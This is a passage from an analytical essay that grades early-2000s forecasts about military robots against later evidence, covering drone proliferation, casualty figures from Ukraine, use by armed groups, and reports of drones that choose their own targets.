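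None of the 203,019 missions was an attack. Ukraine does use ground robots in combat, but the evidence is much less precise. Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones and ground robots can hold and even retake territory. Davyd Aloian, a senior security official, told the outlet that soldiers had begun developing joint attacks by flying and ground machines more than a year earlier and were now "massively starting to implement this". He had an interest in sounding successful, and he didn't say how many attacks there had been. Defense One describes the supply and evacuation robots as fully controlled by people, so they are closer to the PackBots used in Iraq than to anything Sparrow worried about.

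American planners were right about why armies would want robots. In 2006 Thomas Killion, an Army research official, told a conference that unmanned systems should "go where we don't want to risk our precious soldiers". Ukraine's defence ministry gives the same reason twenty years later. But the danger that made robots an urgent need came largely from cheap aerial drones, which the planners of 2000 had not expected.

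The timetables earn more credit under a lenient reading than a strict one. The strict reading uses Congress's definitions and counts only American forces, while the lenient one accepts any armed drone as a strike aircraft and any country's armed ground robots as combat vehicles. Neither the goals nor the "robot army" claim included a cause, so they are not graded on that.

| Claim | Reading | What | When | How much |
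|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 | Strict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Lenient | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| One third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015 | Strict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Lenient | 1 | 0 | Cannot yet be tested |
| Future Combat Systems "robot army" ready by 2012 | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Air Force plan to 2047 | Either | Cannot yet be tested | Cannot yet be tested | Cannot yet be tested |

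The ground-vehicle goal missed its deadline even with Fye and colleagues' 30 percent margin, which would extend it only to 2019 or 2020. A count of missions is no basis for grading the goal's target share leniently, because it doesn't measure what fraction of an army's combat vehicles are robots.

### Why the dates were too early

The way armed forces buy weapons biases official schedules towards optimism. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* points out that a manager's first concern is to keep a programme alive, since nobody can prove the worth of a programme that ends early. Being frank about its problems would help other programmes competing for the same money. Some managers may therefore exaggerate on purpose. Others persuade themselves, asking "Can I believe this?" of good news and "Must I believe this?" of bad news. Outsiders can't tell exaggeration from self-deception, and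 the resulting schedule may be the same. On Future Combat Systems, the article cites RAND's finding that managers felt they "needed to maintain a positive attitude" rather than dwell on problems.

The same thing happened to weapons other than robots. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun that officials and contractors called revolutionary. The Navy abandoned the gun in 2021, partly because the barrels wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power.

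The article relies on selected examples, though, most of them disappointments, and does not measure how often military programmes run late or by how much. One exception is the satellite navigation system now called GPS. Government auditors criticised it in 1977 because its future users had not formally established a need for it, but nearly every American military vehicle and aircraft now depends on it. The article explains these mixed results with Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Ground robots fit that pattern, but so does almost any technology that arrives late, and the law does not help estimate the delay.

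The forecasts in Mullins's study showed no overall tendency towards early or late dates. If weapons resemble the technologies in that study, the early dates here probably come from people with a budget to defend rather than from a general tendency to forecast too early. Optimism also can't explain everything that went wrong. Gates objected to the Army's vehicles partly because two wars had changed what soldiers needed, which could have ended even a programme with a realistic schedule. Congress had chosen its dates to make the services move faster.

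### What a critic can do with a promoter's date

Sparrow and Sharkey had few dates to use besides the official ones, because the people who knew most about these programmes were running them. Both were careful to describe the plans as goals. Sparrow wrote that the Army project "aims" to produce a robot army, and Sharkey that Congress "want" a third of the vehicles unmanned. But neither said how far to trust the schedule.

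Some of that information was public. GAO had already recommended assessing how likely Future Combat Systems was to deliver what the Army needed. Laird quotes a Pentagon roadmap from December 2007 that planned $4 billion for unmanned systems in fiscal 2010, with 93 percent of it for aircraft. That left about $280 million for unmanned systems on land and at sea, which is hard to reconcile with replacing the crews of a third of a new vehicle fleet within five years.

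A critic whose only date for a technology comes from its promoters should treat that date as the earliest plausible one, then check whether the argument works without it. Sparrow's argument does, because he asked what would follow if armies used such machines, whether in 2012 or 2050. Sharkey's depended more on the date, because he wanted international talks to start before it was too late, and a later date would have made them seem less urgent.

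Discounting every forecast about military robots would have been a mistake too. The schedules that slipped were for large programmes, which managers and contractors promoted. Small drones had far less promotion in 2002, and the Pentagon's planners expected only a few hundred aircraft during a decade in which the armed forces came to own thousands.

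## Cheap drones, an arms race and use by terrorists

Sharkey gave his most testable warning on 27 February 2008, in a talk at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. The University of Sheffield summarised it in a press release, *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity* (2008). Sharkey estimated that a small GPS-guided drone with an autopilot would cost about £250 to make. He said that the new robot weapons would be "fairly easy to copy" and that the first steps towards an international arms race were already visible. He also warned that it might not be long before robots replaced suicide bombers as a standard terrorist weapon. The Register (2008), a technology news site, mocked his "basic killbot" the same day and mentioned that he belonged to the actors' union.

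### The £250 drone

Sharkey may not have meant that £250 would buy a weapon. The press release gives the price just after a remark about how little skill it would take to make autonomous robot weapons, and The Register pictured a home-made cruise missile. But iTnews' *UK scientist warns of terrorist robots* reported that the drone "could be used to scout out targets". Sharkey was reluctant to explain how to make one, so outsiders couldn't check his figure.

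CIO Insight's *Killer Robots Pose Militant Threat* converted Sharkey's £250 to $490. Ukraine pays more for its average drone. In 2024 it signed contracts for 1.6 million drones worth 114 billion hryvnias, according to OSW's *Game of drones*, an October 2025 study from a Polish research centre. That is about 71,000 hryvnias, or $1,700, per drone, though the average presumably includes some much larger aircraft. A basic FPV drone, the small kind that a pilot steers through a live camera view, costs a few hundred dollars. £250 in 2008 is worth a little over £400 today, so Sharkey's figure was about right for the cheapest drones that now kill soldiers.

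But those drones don't fit the rest of his description, because a person flies them. Russia's Geran, based on an Iranian design called the Shahed, does fly itself to a set of coordinates, but its estimated price is tens of thousands of dollars. A Ukrainian charity, the Prytula Foundation, reports shooting down Gerans with interceptor drones that cost under $2,000 each (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

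### From three states to 54

Only three states had armed drones in 2010, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army. The longest recent series comes from the campaign group Drone Wars UK, which counts states with armed medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, large reusable aircraft like the Predator and Reaper. The March 2025 figure below is from the group's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), and the others are from its *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread*.

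| Date | States with large armed drones |
|---|---|
| Start of 2021 | 20 |
| May 2022 | 26 |
| March 2023 | 34 |
| End of 2023 | 43 |
| March 2025 | 48 |
| November 2026 | 54 |

Other counts don't quite match this series. In 2016 the political scientists Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, put the number of states with armed drones at "almost a dozen". The Diplomat's *The consequences of global armed drone proliferation* (2016) gave 19 for the same year, from a database kept by the think tank New America. Molloy writes that 118 nations have armed drones today, but gives no source and may be counting much smaller aircraft.

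Most other countries bought their drones ready-made, although Sharkey had expected them to copy American robots. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank, records 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries between 2018 and 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of those sales, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent. The American share was small because the US government kept to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement that limits exports of missiles and large drones. The Sheffield press release's list of nine countries working on robot weapons did not include Turkey or Iran.

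Turkey's main drone export is the Bayraktar TB2, which generally costs less or performs better than its rivals, according to International Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* (2024). It owes much of its reputation to the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June and was using them in combat that autumn. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) suggests that Turkish contractors may have flown them, given how quickly they were put to use.

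Azerbaijan also used Israeli loitering munitions, including the Harop, a descendant of the anti-radar Harpy, and it won the 2020 war in six weeks. Manufacturers had been making loitering munitions since the late 1980s, but CNAS found that they attracted significant international interest only after that war. If most armies noticed these weapons in 2020, Sharkey did so about twelve years earlier.

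The spread of large armed drones has slowed. The number of states with them more than doubled in the three years to the end of 2023, but has risen by only about a quarter in the three years since. Drone Wars UK thinks Turkey's main manufacturer may be at full capacity, or most states that want and can afford such drones may already have them. Some buyers may also be waiting to see whether cheap one-way drones are better value. Drone Wars UK's count excludes one-way drones, the most common weapons of the war in Ukraine, so the table doesn't show how far those have spread.

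### Ukraine and Russia

Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, by Molloy's account. OSW put the country's output at 2.2 million in 2024 and expected more than 4.5 million in 2025. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. Zelensky was advertising his own government's success, but official purchases point the same way. By early October the defence ministry had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same part of 2025, Powers reported. (The headline's "370%" overstates the rise, which was about 270 percent, and the figure is for deliveries, not production.)

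Russia has kept pace, and each army has adopted the other's ideas. One example is the fibre-optic drone, which is immune to radio jamming because its pilot controls it through a cable. According to OSW, Ukraine had early models in 2023 but gave up on them. Russia brought its own to the front in the summer of 2024 and used them in large numbers early in 2025, which helped it push Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region. Ukrainian units received theirs that April, less than a year after Russia's reached the front, which supports Sharkey's claim that such weapons would be easy to copy.

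*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) describes an "arms race" between Russia and Ukraine in jamming and in resisting it. Zelensky said that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions next year, citing internal Russian documents that he said Ukrainian intelligence had obtained (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). He is asking allies for money, so he has an interest in making the threat look large.

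There was much less sign of a race in 2008, so "first steps" was a fair description. As late as 2014, Kreps wrote in *Drone Proliferation* that only the United States, Israel and Britain had used armed drones in combat. Unarmed drones were spreading faster. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who else has drones*, US government auditors found that the number of countries with any kind of drone rose from about 41 in their 2004 report to at least 76 by the end of 2011.

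### How many casualties drones cause

Early in the war, artillery caused about 80 percent of casualties, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian recruit reaches the front. Thirty minutes later, the drones find him*. By 2025 drones had replaced it as the main cause. OSW attributed 70 to 80 percent of Russia's killed and wounded to drones, citing a March 2025 New York Times article rather than its own count. In that article, a Ukrainian member of parliament estimated that drones caused about 70 percent of both sides' losses, not just Russia's, and commanders said drones caused as much as 80 percent of casualties in some battles.

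Zelensky's figures for March 2026 give drones an even higher share, 96 percent. He said that drones had killed or seriously wounded 33,988 Russians that month, and "artillery and other strikes" another 1,363 (Ukrinform's *Zelensky* (2026)). The numbers come from the ePoints reward scheme, which counts only hits that units can prove on video (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 35,000 confirmed russian losses*).

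A drone films its own attack, but nobody may be filming when a shell, mine or bullet kills a soldier, so the method is biased towards drones. Kabachynskyi's article for a Ukrainian outlet, *Russia hits grim high in March 2026, losing 35,351 troops*, concedes that nobody can fully verify losses from artillery strikes and small-arms fights. The bias need not be enormous to explain the gap between 80 and 96 percent. If the count of drone casualties is right and drones' true share was 80 percent, other weapons caused about 8,500 casualties that month, and the scheme missed roughly 7,100 of them.

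The monthly totals are steady. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026) gives between 26,000 and 34,000 Russian casualties for every full month from January to September, and 302,000 by 25 October. The total for all of 2025 was 240,000, according to Army Technology (2026). But Ukraine is counting its enemy's losses and has a strong incentive to publish large numbers.

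Most estimates from outside the ministry are near 80 percent. Molloy and The Kyiv Independent both attribute about that share of battlefield casualties to drones. These estimates are a weak independent check, since people outside the two armies rely heavily on Ukrainian officials and soldiers for this information. Still, even the lowest of these estimates makes drones the main cause of casualties in the largest war in Europe since 1945.

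They achieve this more through numbers than reliability. OSW estimates that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets because of armour and jamming.

### Armed groups and the suicide bomber

Islamic State was the first armed group to worry Western armies with small drones. It released footage from one in August 2014. The Diplomat reported that by mid-2016 the American-led coalition in Iraq had announced destroying five of the group's drones within a year, and that there were signs the group was trying to arm them. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State regularly dropped small explosives on Iraqi troops from modified hobby drones, in addition to sending hundreds of suicide car bombs against the same troops.

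Other groups got better drones from Iran, which CNAS says has supplied one-way attack drones to groups including Hezbollah, the Houthis in Yemen and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Houthis have used drones against ships in the Red Sea since late 2023. When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, it used small drones against Israel's cameras and remote-controlled guns along the Gaza border, but gunmen on the ground did most of the killing. Mexican drug cartels have used drones to drop explosives on rivals and the police since about 2020.

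Colombia has the clearest yearly figures. ACLED, a project that records political violence around the world, counted 38 drone attacks by armed groups there in 2024 and 149 in 2025, The Guardian reported. The defence ministry counted none in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025. Both counts rose steeply, though the ministry's 2025 figure is more than double ACLED's. Attacks spread from 12 municipalities in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and most targeted police, army patrols or rival groups. Colombian guerrillas had rarely used suicide bombers, so drones had few suicide attacks to replace.

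In Africa, both governments and their enemies now fly armed drones. An aid specialist quoted in the ICRC's *Militaries are drone-happy but populations are living in terror* (2026) said that the army, the M23 rebels and private military companies were all using them in eastern Congo. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) cites ACLED's count of at least 2,670 people killed by drones in Sudan in 2025, a 600 percent increase in a year. That count includes people killed by the Sudanese army as well as by the paramilitary force it is fighting. *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026) concludes that easier access to drones has given Africa's armed groups an advantage.

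Suicide bombers have not disappeared. They killed more than 250 people in Sri Lanka in April 2019 and more than 90 in Kerman, Iran, in January 2024. Such attacks became rarer worldwide after Islamic State lost its territory in Iraq and Syria, but that loss explains the decline better than a switch to drones does. *The Evolution of Terrorism‐Related Injuries in the Sahel* reports that surgeons there have begun to see injuries from armed drones in addition to those from improvised explosives.

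Most of these groups are also more like small armies than the secret cells that the word "terrorist" suggested in 2008. They control territory or are fighting a war, and they mainly use drones against soldiers and police. Sharkey was right that armed groups would adopt flying robots, but there is little evidence that they did so as a substitute for suicide bombing.

### Have drones changed war?

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Antonio Calcara and four co-authors, argued that drones did well in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh mainly because the other side's air defences were weak or badly used. A year later Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued that even the war in Ukraine was less new than it looked. He wrote that armies were losing tanks at rates similar to those of the world wars. Some offensives had broken through and others had stalled,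 although both sides had much the same weapons throughout, so he thought tactics and preparation mattered more than technology.

Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann had made a similar forecast in 2016. They thought drones would rarely be "winning weapons" between states because air defences could shoot them down, and that governments would use them mostly against terrorists and domestic opponents. The early months of the war in Ukraine seemed to prove them right. Meduza's *How drones change everything and nothing* (2025) recounts that Ukraine lost almost all its Bayraktars once Russia's air defences were working properly. Their prediction about domestic use has also held up fairly well. At the end of 2023, Drone Wars UK found that 15 countries had used large armed drones inside their own borders and 12 had used them in other states.

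The argument from air defence does not apply to small drones. A Bayraktar has to survive many flights to be worth its price, but an FPV drone is meant to be destroyed on its first. Kostiuk and colleagues found that Ukraine's older missile systems worked against large drones but quickly became impractical against swarms of small ones, because each missile cost far more than its target. Horowitz and his co-authors limited their analysis to "current-generation drones" in the abstract of *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, so newer drones count only partly against their conclusions. But they also called it unwarranted to claim that drones would "soon" remake warfare, and six years later a war began in which drones did much to remake it.

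Drones have changed how both armies fight on the front line in Ukraine. Euromaidan Press describes a "kill zone" reaching 20 to 25 kilometres on each side of the line, which Russian soldiers now try to cross in groups of two or three instead of behind columns of armour. Both armies have pulled tanks and artillery several kilometres back. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, cites a Ukrainian official who said Russian drones "fully control" some of the roads that supply Ukrainian-held towns, even though no Russian soldiers are on them.

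Biddle's argument holds up better as a claim about who wins. CIA director John Ratcliffe said in July 2026 that Russia had gained only about 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in eighteen months. Drones have caused extremely heavy losses for both sides when they attack, and the result looks more like the trench warfare of 1916 than a revolution that gives victory to whoever has the new weapon. The historian Edward Luttwak wrote in 2023 that drones would not decide the war. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Killing machines* (2025) replied that they had undoubtedly changed it, which can be true even if Luttwak is right.

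Ukraine may also be unusually well suited to drones. OSW points to a front of more than 1,200 kilometres, lined with minefields and fortifications, where troops move slowly and in small groups. It expects drone use to keep growing but thinks drones will remain a complement to artillery and anti-tank missiles. Ukraine also turned to drones partly because it was short of shells, and an army with plenty of artillery and aircraft might not rely on them as much.

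### What Sharkey missed

Sharkey noticed one of the main causes when he gave "ready-made components for the amateur market" as a reason robot weapons would need little skill to make. But he put most of the blame on military programmes, above all the Pentagon's, and expected terrorists to copy what those programmes produced. Much of the technology came instead from companies that sold camera drones to hobbyists. In 2024 Chinese factories made 98 percent of the drones under seven kilograms that Ukraine imported, nearly 600,000 of them, according to OSW. One Ukrainian soldier told Molloy that his childhood hobby had become a main way of destroying infantry and equipment.

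The larger omission was a war between two industrial states. Hobby drones were on sale throughout the 2010s, and for most of that decade armed groups and a few armies used them in small numbers. Production reached the millions only after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the Ukrainian government began spending billions of dollars a year on drones. The 2008 press release gave readers reason to worry about American laboratories and terrorist workshops, but no reason to expect that a European army would become the largest user of cheap armed drones.

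These are the grades for the three claims on a strict and a lenient reading. On the strict reading, £250 must be the price of a complete weapon, only armed drones count towards an arms race, and drones must have displaced suicide bombing. On the lenient reading, £250 can be the price of an unarmed drone, the earlier spread of unarmed models counts towards an arms race, and drones need only have become a standard weapon of armed groups.

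| Claim | Reading | What | When | How much | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS drone with autopilot for about £250 | Strict | 1 | Cannot yet be tested | 0 | No mark |
| | Lenient | 1 | Cannot yet be tested | 1 | No mark |
| Easy to copy, and an arms race beginning in 2008 | Strict | 1 | 0 | No mark | 0 |
| | Lenient | 1 | 0.5 | No mark | 0.5 |
| Robots replace the suicide bomber before long | Strict | 0 | 0 | No mark | 0 |
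| | Lenient | 1 | 0.5 | No mark | 1 |

The £250 claim gets no timing mark because it was about prices in 2008, and Sharkey gave no breakdown to check against those prices. On the lenient reading, the terrorism claim gets half marks for timing because Islamic State was using armed drones within about nine years, but most other groups took them up only after 2020. Its mark for cause rises to 1 because many armed groups started with ready-made amateur equipment, although the Houthis and Hezbollah relied on Iran.

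## Weapons that choose their own targets

Drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, but people steer most of those drones. The best-known warning of the 2000s was that people would lose that control. In a 2007 Guardian article, Sharkey foresaw a world "where robots decide who, where and when to kill". He repeated the phrase in his winter 2008 newsletter article, and neither article gave a date. Discover's report on his warning, *Killer military robots gaining independence*, said only that it would happen "eventually".

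Sharkey wrote that most robots in combat were "extensions of human fighters", and that firing from a Predator carried only the ethical responsibilities of a traditional air strike. He did not claim that weapons were already choosing their own targets, but he was worried because American military planners wanted machines that made their own decisions about killing. Such machines would be cheap and need fewer people, so a single soldier could start a large attack.

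### How people were expected to lose control

Sparrow made a more careful forecast in the same year. He thought that requiring a person to approve each use of lethal force would work "in the short-to-medium term". After that, he expected that armies would probably drop the requirement, because the pressures that make robots attractive also favour letting them choose targets and open fire.

One of those pressures was speed. Sparrow expected that in some kinds of combat, especially in the air, a person would often have too little time to make a decision. Another was the radio link between the weapon and its supervisor, which he called "an obvious weak point". An enemy could jam it, hills could block it, and a successful attack on the communications network might disable every robot at once. He also expected competition to make both problems worse. Once one country had weapons that could fight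 without supervision, every other country would have a strong reason to build them.

This forecast does not depend on Sparrow's strong definition of autonomy. It only requires a machine that can identify a target and attack it.

In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in the US Army War College's journal, Adams (2001) argued mainly that weapons would become too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, and that commanders would have more data than they could use. He thought systems already under development would increasingly work without meaningful human involvement.

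*Four… three… two… one… I am now authorized to use physical force!*, an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post about Sharkey's warning, suggested that the human might stay in the loop but do little more than rubber-stamp the machine's choices. An operator with too much information and too little time would come to trust the software, so his formal approval would not be "a morally considered decision".

### The Harpy

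The Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar munition, is the best-established example of a weapon that chooses its own target. Its makers designed it to select which radar to attack, and nobody seriously disputes that it does.

The Harpy attacks equipment, but equipment usually has people beside it, so a Harpy that hits a radar may well kill the crew. Sharkey made this point against a US Navy document that proposed to solve the ethical problem with the rule "Let machines target other machines". He argued that a robot could not pinpoint a weapon without pinpointing the person using it.

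But the Harpy entered service in the 1990s. If it counts as a weapon that chooses its own targets, Sharkey's warning was already true when he published it. The warning is a forecast only if it refers to weapons that search for people and vehicles in places where most objects in the camera's view are not targets.

The Harpy's descendants have not become steadily more autonomous. The Harop, which Azerbaijan flew in 2020, gives its operator more control than the Harpy's crew had, because it has a camera that lets the operator watch the target and call off the attack.

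### Jamming and terminal guidance in Ukraine

An FPV pilot depends on two radio signals, one carrying commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. A jammer transmits on the same frequencies so that the receiver can't pick out the real signal. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares the drone's signal to an Eminem song. Someone can drown it out with a bigger speaker, or play another rapper at the same speed so that the listener can't follow either.

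Depending on their programming, some jammed drones fly on, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. Secret's unit learned that by switching its jammer on and off, it could keep the second kind circling in one place until the fuel ran out.

Terminal guidance removes much of this weakness, because the drone no longer needs a pilot for the last part of the flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone outside Kyiv. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, made it by adding a camera and a small computer to an ordinary FPV drone. The pilot flew it with a control stick, found an old car moving along a dirt road and selected it on his video screen. A red flash showed that the software had locked on. He let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the car.

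The drone's software can take over for the last 500 metres. It learned from hours of combat footage and recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the drone. The head of the test team said that people always select the target. The company's founder described his products as "just sort of calculators", but said the same kind of software could be made to choose a target.

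The most detailed figures on how well this works come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials.

| | Steered by hand | With autonomous navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drones that hit the target | 10 to 20 percent | 70 to 80 percent |
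| Drones needed per target | 8 or 9 | 1 or 2 |

In combat the software could lock on from about a kilometre away on average, up from 300 metres in earlier versions, and from as far as two kilometres in good conditions. New operators could learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

These numbers probably make the software look better than it is. Some of the people CSIS interviewed sell it, and a "hit" could mean landing within a reasonable radius instead of striking a particular point. OSW later estimated that most FPV strikes fail, so either most drones still had no such guidance in 2025 or it worked less well than CSIS's sources said. But even half the reported improvement would give an army good reason to buy the software, particularly an army short of trained pilots.

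Few drones had AI guidance at first. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half of one percent of the nearly two million drones the country built that year. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. That is less than one percent of the 4.5 million drones that OSW expected Ukraine to make in 2025, although Auterion was only one of several suppliers. There is no good public total for 2026. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones are becoming more common and that jamming may be losing its effect on them.

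The operator of one of these drones still takes most of the morally important steps. He finds the target, decides to attack it and tells the software to lock on. According to CSIS, he can also override the software. But he can do that only while the radio link works, and the main reason for buying the software is that the link often fails near the target. If a child steps out beside the target after jamming starts, the operator may be unable to turn the drone away. Soldiers already had no such control over an artillery shell or a Javelin missile in flight.

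In some units the software has also begun to help with the search. In Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report on Ukrainian forces, someone describes a system that spots a target from a kilometre away and puts a square around it, even when the operator can't see it. The headline means "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator", but that description covers only finding the target. An operator who sees the square can still decide not to attack, but if he can't make out what is inside it, he has little basis for deciding. This is close to the prediction in the Oxford post.

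### Reports of drones that choose for themselves

The first widely reported case came from Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel monitoring the arms embargo reported that, when forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar retreated from Tripoli the year before, convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors. The panel added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

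The panel did not write that a robot had killed people on its own, though many newspapers took the passage to report the first such case. "Remotely engaged" suggests a pilot, and the "or" leaves open which weapons attacked which convoys. The sentence about programming describes what the Kargu-2 could do, and the panel did not identify an attack in which it had worked that way or anyone it had killed. The manufacturer's chief executive later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had a reputation to protect, but the company had also advertised the drone's autonomy to help sell it. The panel's report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya but weak evidence that it chose its own targets there.

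The technical evidence is better for the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Ukraine's military intelligence agency published a description of it in June 2025, when Russia was flying it mainly in the Sumy region. The agency reported that the V2U searches for and selects targets by itself. Its computer is a Chinese product built around the Jetson Orin, an Nvidia module for running AI software on small machines. The drone appears to navigate by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the ground.

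Investigators can identify a drone's hardware from its wreckage, but it is harder to tell what the software did in flight. The components do make the agency's claim plausible. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, explains that modules of this type can detect and classify possible targets, whereas a drone needs only a computer the size of a credit card to stay on course towards a target that an operator has picked. A drone that can classify targets needs no new technology to attack without a person confirming the choice.

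The study states as fact that Russian drones and missiles can navigate without satellites, lock on to targets automatically and keep going after losing contact with the operator. It attributes to Ukrainian intelligence officials the claim that some can also search for targets and choose which to attack.

More such reports followed in the second half of 2026, many of them from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who advised the defence ministry and then the president. On 1 July he said that a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone, had struck a Ukrainian site without a pilot, according to Lenta.ru's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026). In September he said that drones of this family search for and hit targets autonomously, according to Lenta.ru's *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026).

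Articles that quote Beskrestnov all count as one source. That includes those in the Russian outlet Lenta.ru, which only repeat what he said and so don't amount to Russian confirmation. He knows the subject well and has often been early to notice new Russian equipment, but he also works for a government that wants its allies to take the threat seriously. Russian editors, meanwhile, have no reason to doubt a story that makes Russian weapons look advanced. His statements are probably right about at least some drones.

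### The strike on Kyiv

On 2 December 2026 Russia sent 35 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight. President Zelensky said that evening that eight people had died, while the headline of the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) gives the death toll as ten. One drone hit a car park beside the National Opera and damaged the German embassy across the street.

Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that these drones had "an autonomous guidance system", and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. She draws on the Molfar and AIN study for this, so her report is not separate confirmation. The first claim is also weaker than the second. A drone with "autonomous guidance" may only be matching camera images to stored ones, as American Tomahawk missiles did in the 1980s, to find its way to a target that a person chose.

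A person may also have been steering the drones. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, reported in October that the drones hitting Kyiv carried cameras and mesh radios that relay signals from drone to drone. Such a network can keep an operator in touch with a drone far beyond the range of a single transmitter, which would be of little use if the software did everything.

Beskrestnov's account of what happens under jamming is the strongest reason to think that software chose some of the targets. Skuratov (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, summarises a Financial Times report in which Beskrestnov explained that the standard program makes a jammed drone keep looking for a target until it runs out of fuel. With a different setting, the drone strikes wherever it is. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike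 wherever they happen*, quotes him as saying that electronic warfare cannot bring these drones down or redirect them. Secret's unit has had more success. It showed reporters maps on which Russian drones began to avoid its position after it set up a jammer, though those drones may have been other models.

If Beskrestnov is right, the first setting turns a drone into an autonomous weapon once the jamming starts, even if an officer gave it a target before take-off. The second setting is stranger, because neither a person nor the software selects the building that the drone hits, and none of the warnings of the 2000s described quite that situation.

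Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst whom Kryzhanivska cites, thinks Russia is using Kyiv as a test range. By his count, 60 to 65 jet-powered drones attacked the city in daylight within 48 hours, although such drones are more effective at night. He argues that daylight gives their cameras better pictures for training, and that residents' videos show the Russians what the drones hit. This fits the timing, but Russia could also have attacked by day to frighten people. It is well established that drones with advanced guidance killed people in the middle of Kyiv, but any estimate of how many of those drones chose their own targets is an inference.

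### Speed or jamming

Adams expected people to stop making targeting decisions because they would be too slow and too few. Ukraine does have too many drones for commanders to follow, but both armies responded by training enormous numbers of pilots, most of whom fly one drone at a time. An FPV pilot who has spotted a truck usually has several seconds or even minutes to decide what to do. That is enough time, but the pilot's radio link to the drone may not work.

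According to the Molfar and AIN study, a country without a satellite network like Starlink or a chain of relays can attack distant targets only if it knows their coordinates in advance, so it can hit a power station but not a moving train. A drone that searches an area by itself doesn't have this limit, which makes it useful even when nobody is jamming. The study adds that when drones are cheap and plentiful, an army can tolerate software that is wrong a quarter of the time.

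Sparrow therefore identified both the more important cause and the less important one. But jamming did not make autonomy inevitable. Fibre-optic drones solve the same problem and keep a person in control until impact. Mesh radios do something similar over longer distances. Armies wanted drones that jamming couldn't stop, and they have bought some that need a pilot and some that don't. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst quoted by Laichter and Moroziuk, said that any advantage in this contest is temporary. If one side finds a reliable way to detect or cut the cables, autonomous software will look more attractive.

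Speed may yet matter in air defence, the kind of combat in which Sparrow thought it would matter first. The Phalanx gun already fires on its own because a missile leaves its crew no time to react, and jet-powered drones give defenders less time than the older, propeller-driven models did.

### How the definition changes the grade

Analysts of the whole war generally say that people still do much of the work. CSIS concluded that, as of about the end of 2024, Ukraine's systems typically did not find, select and engage targets on their own, and that decisions to attack remained "squarely in the human domain". It cites an assault near the village of Lyptsi that December, in which Ukraine used no infantry and people remotely operated dozens of ground robots and FPV drones.

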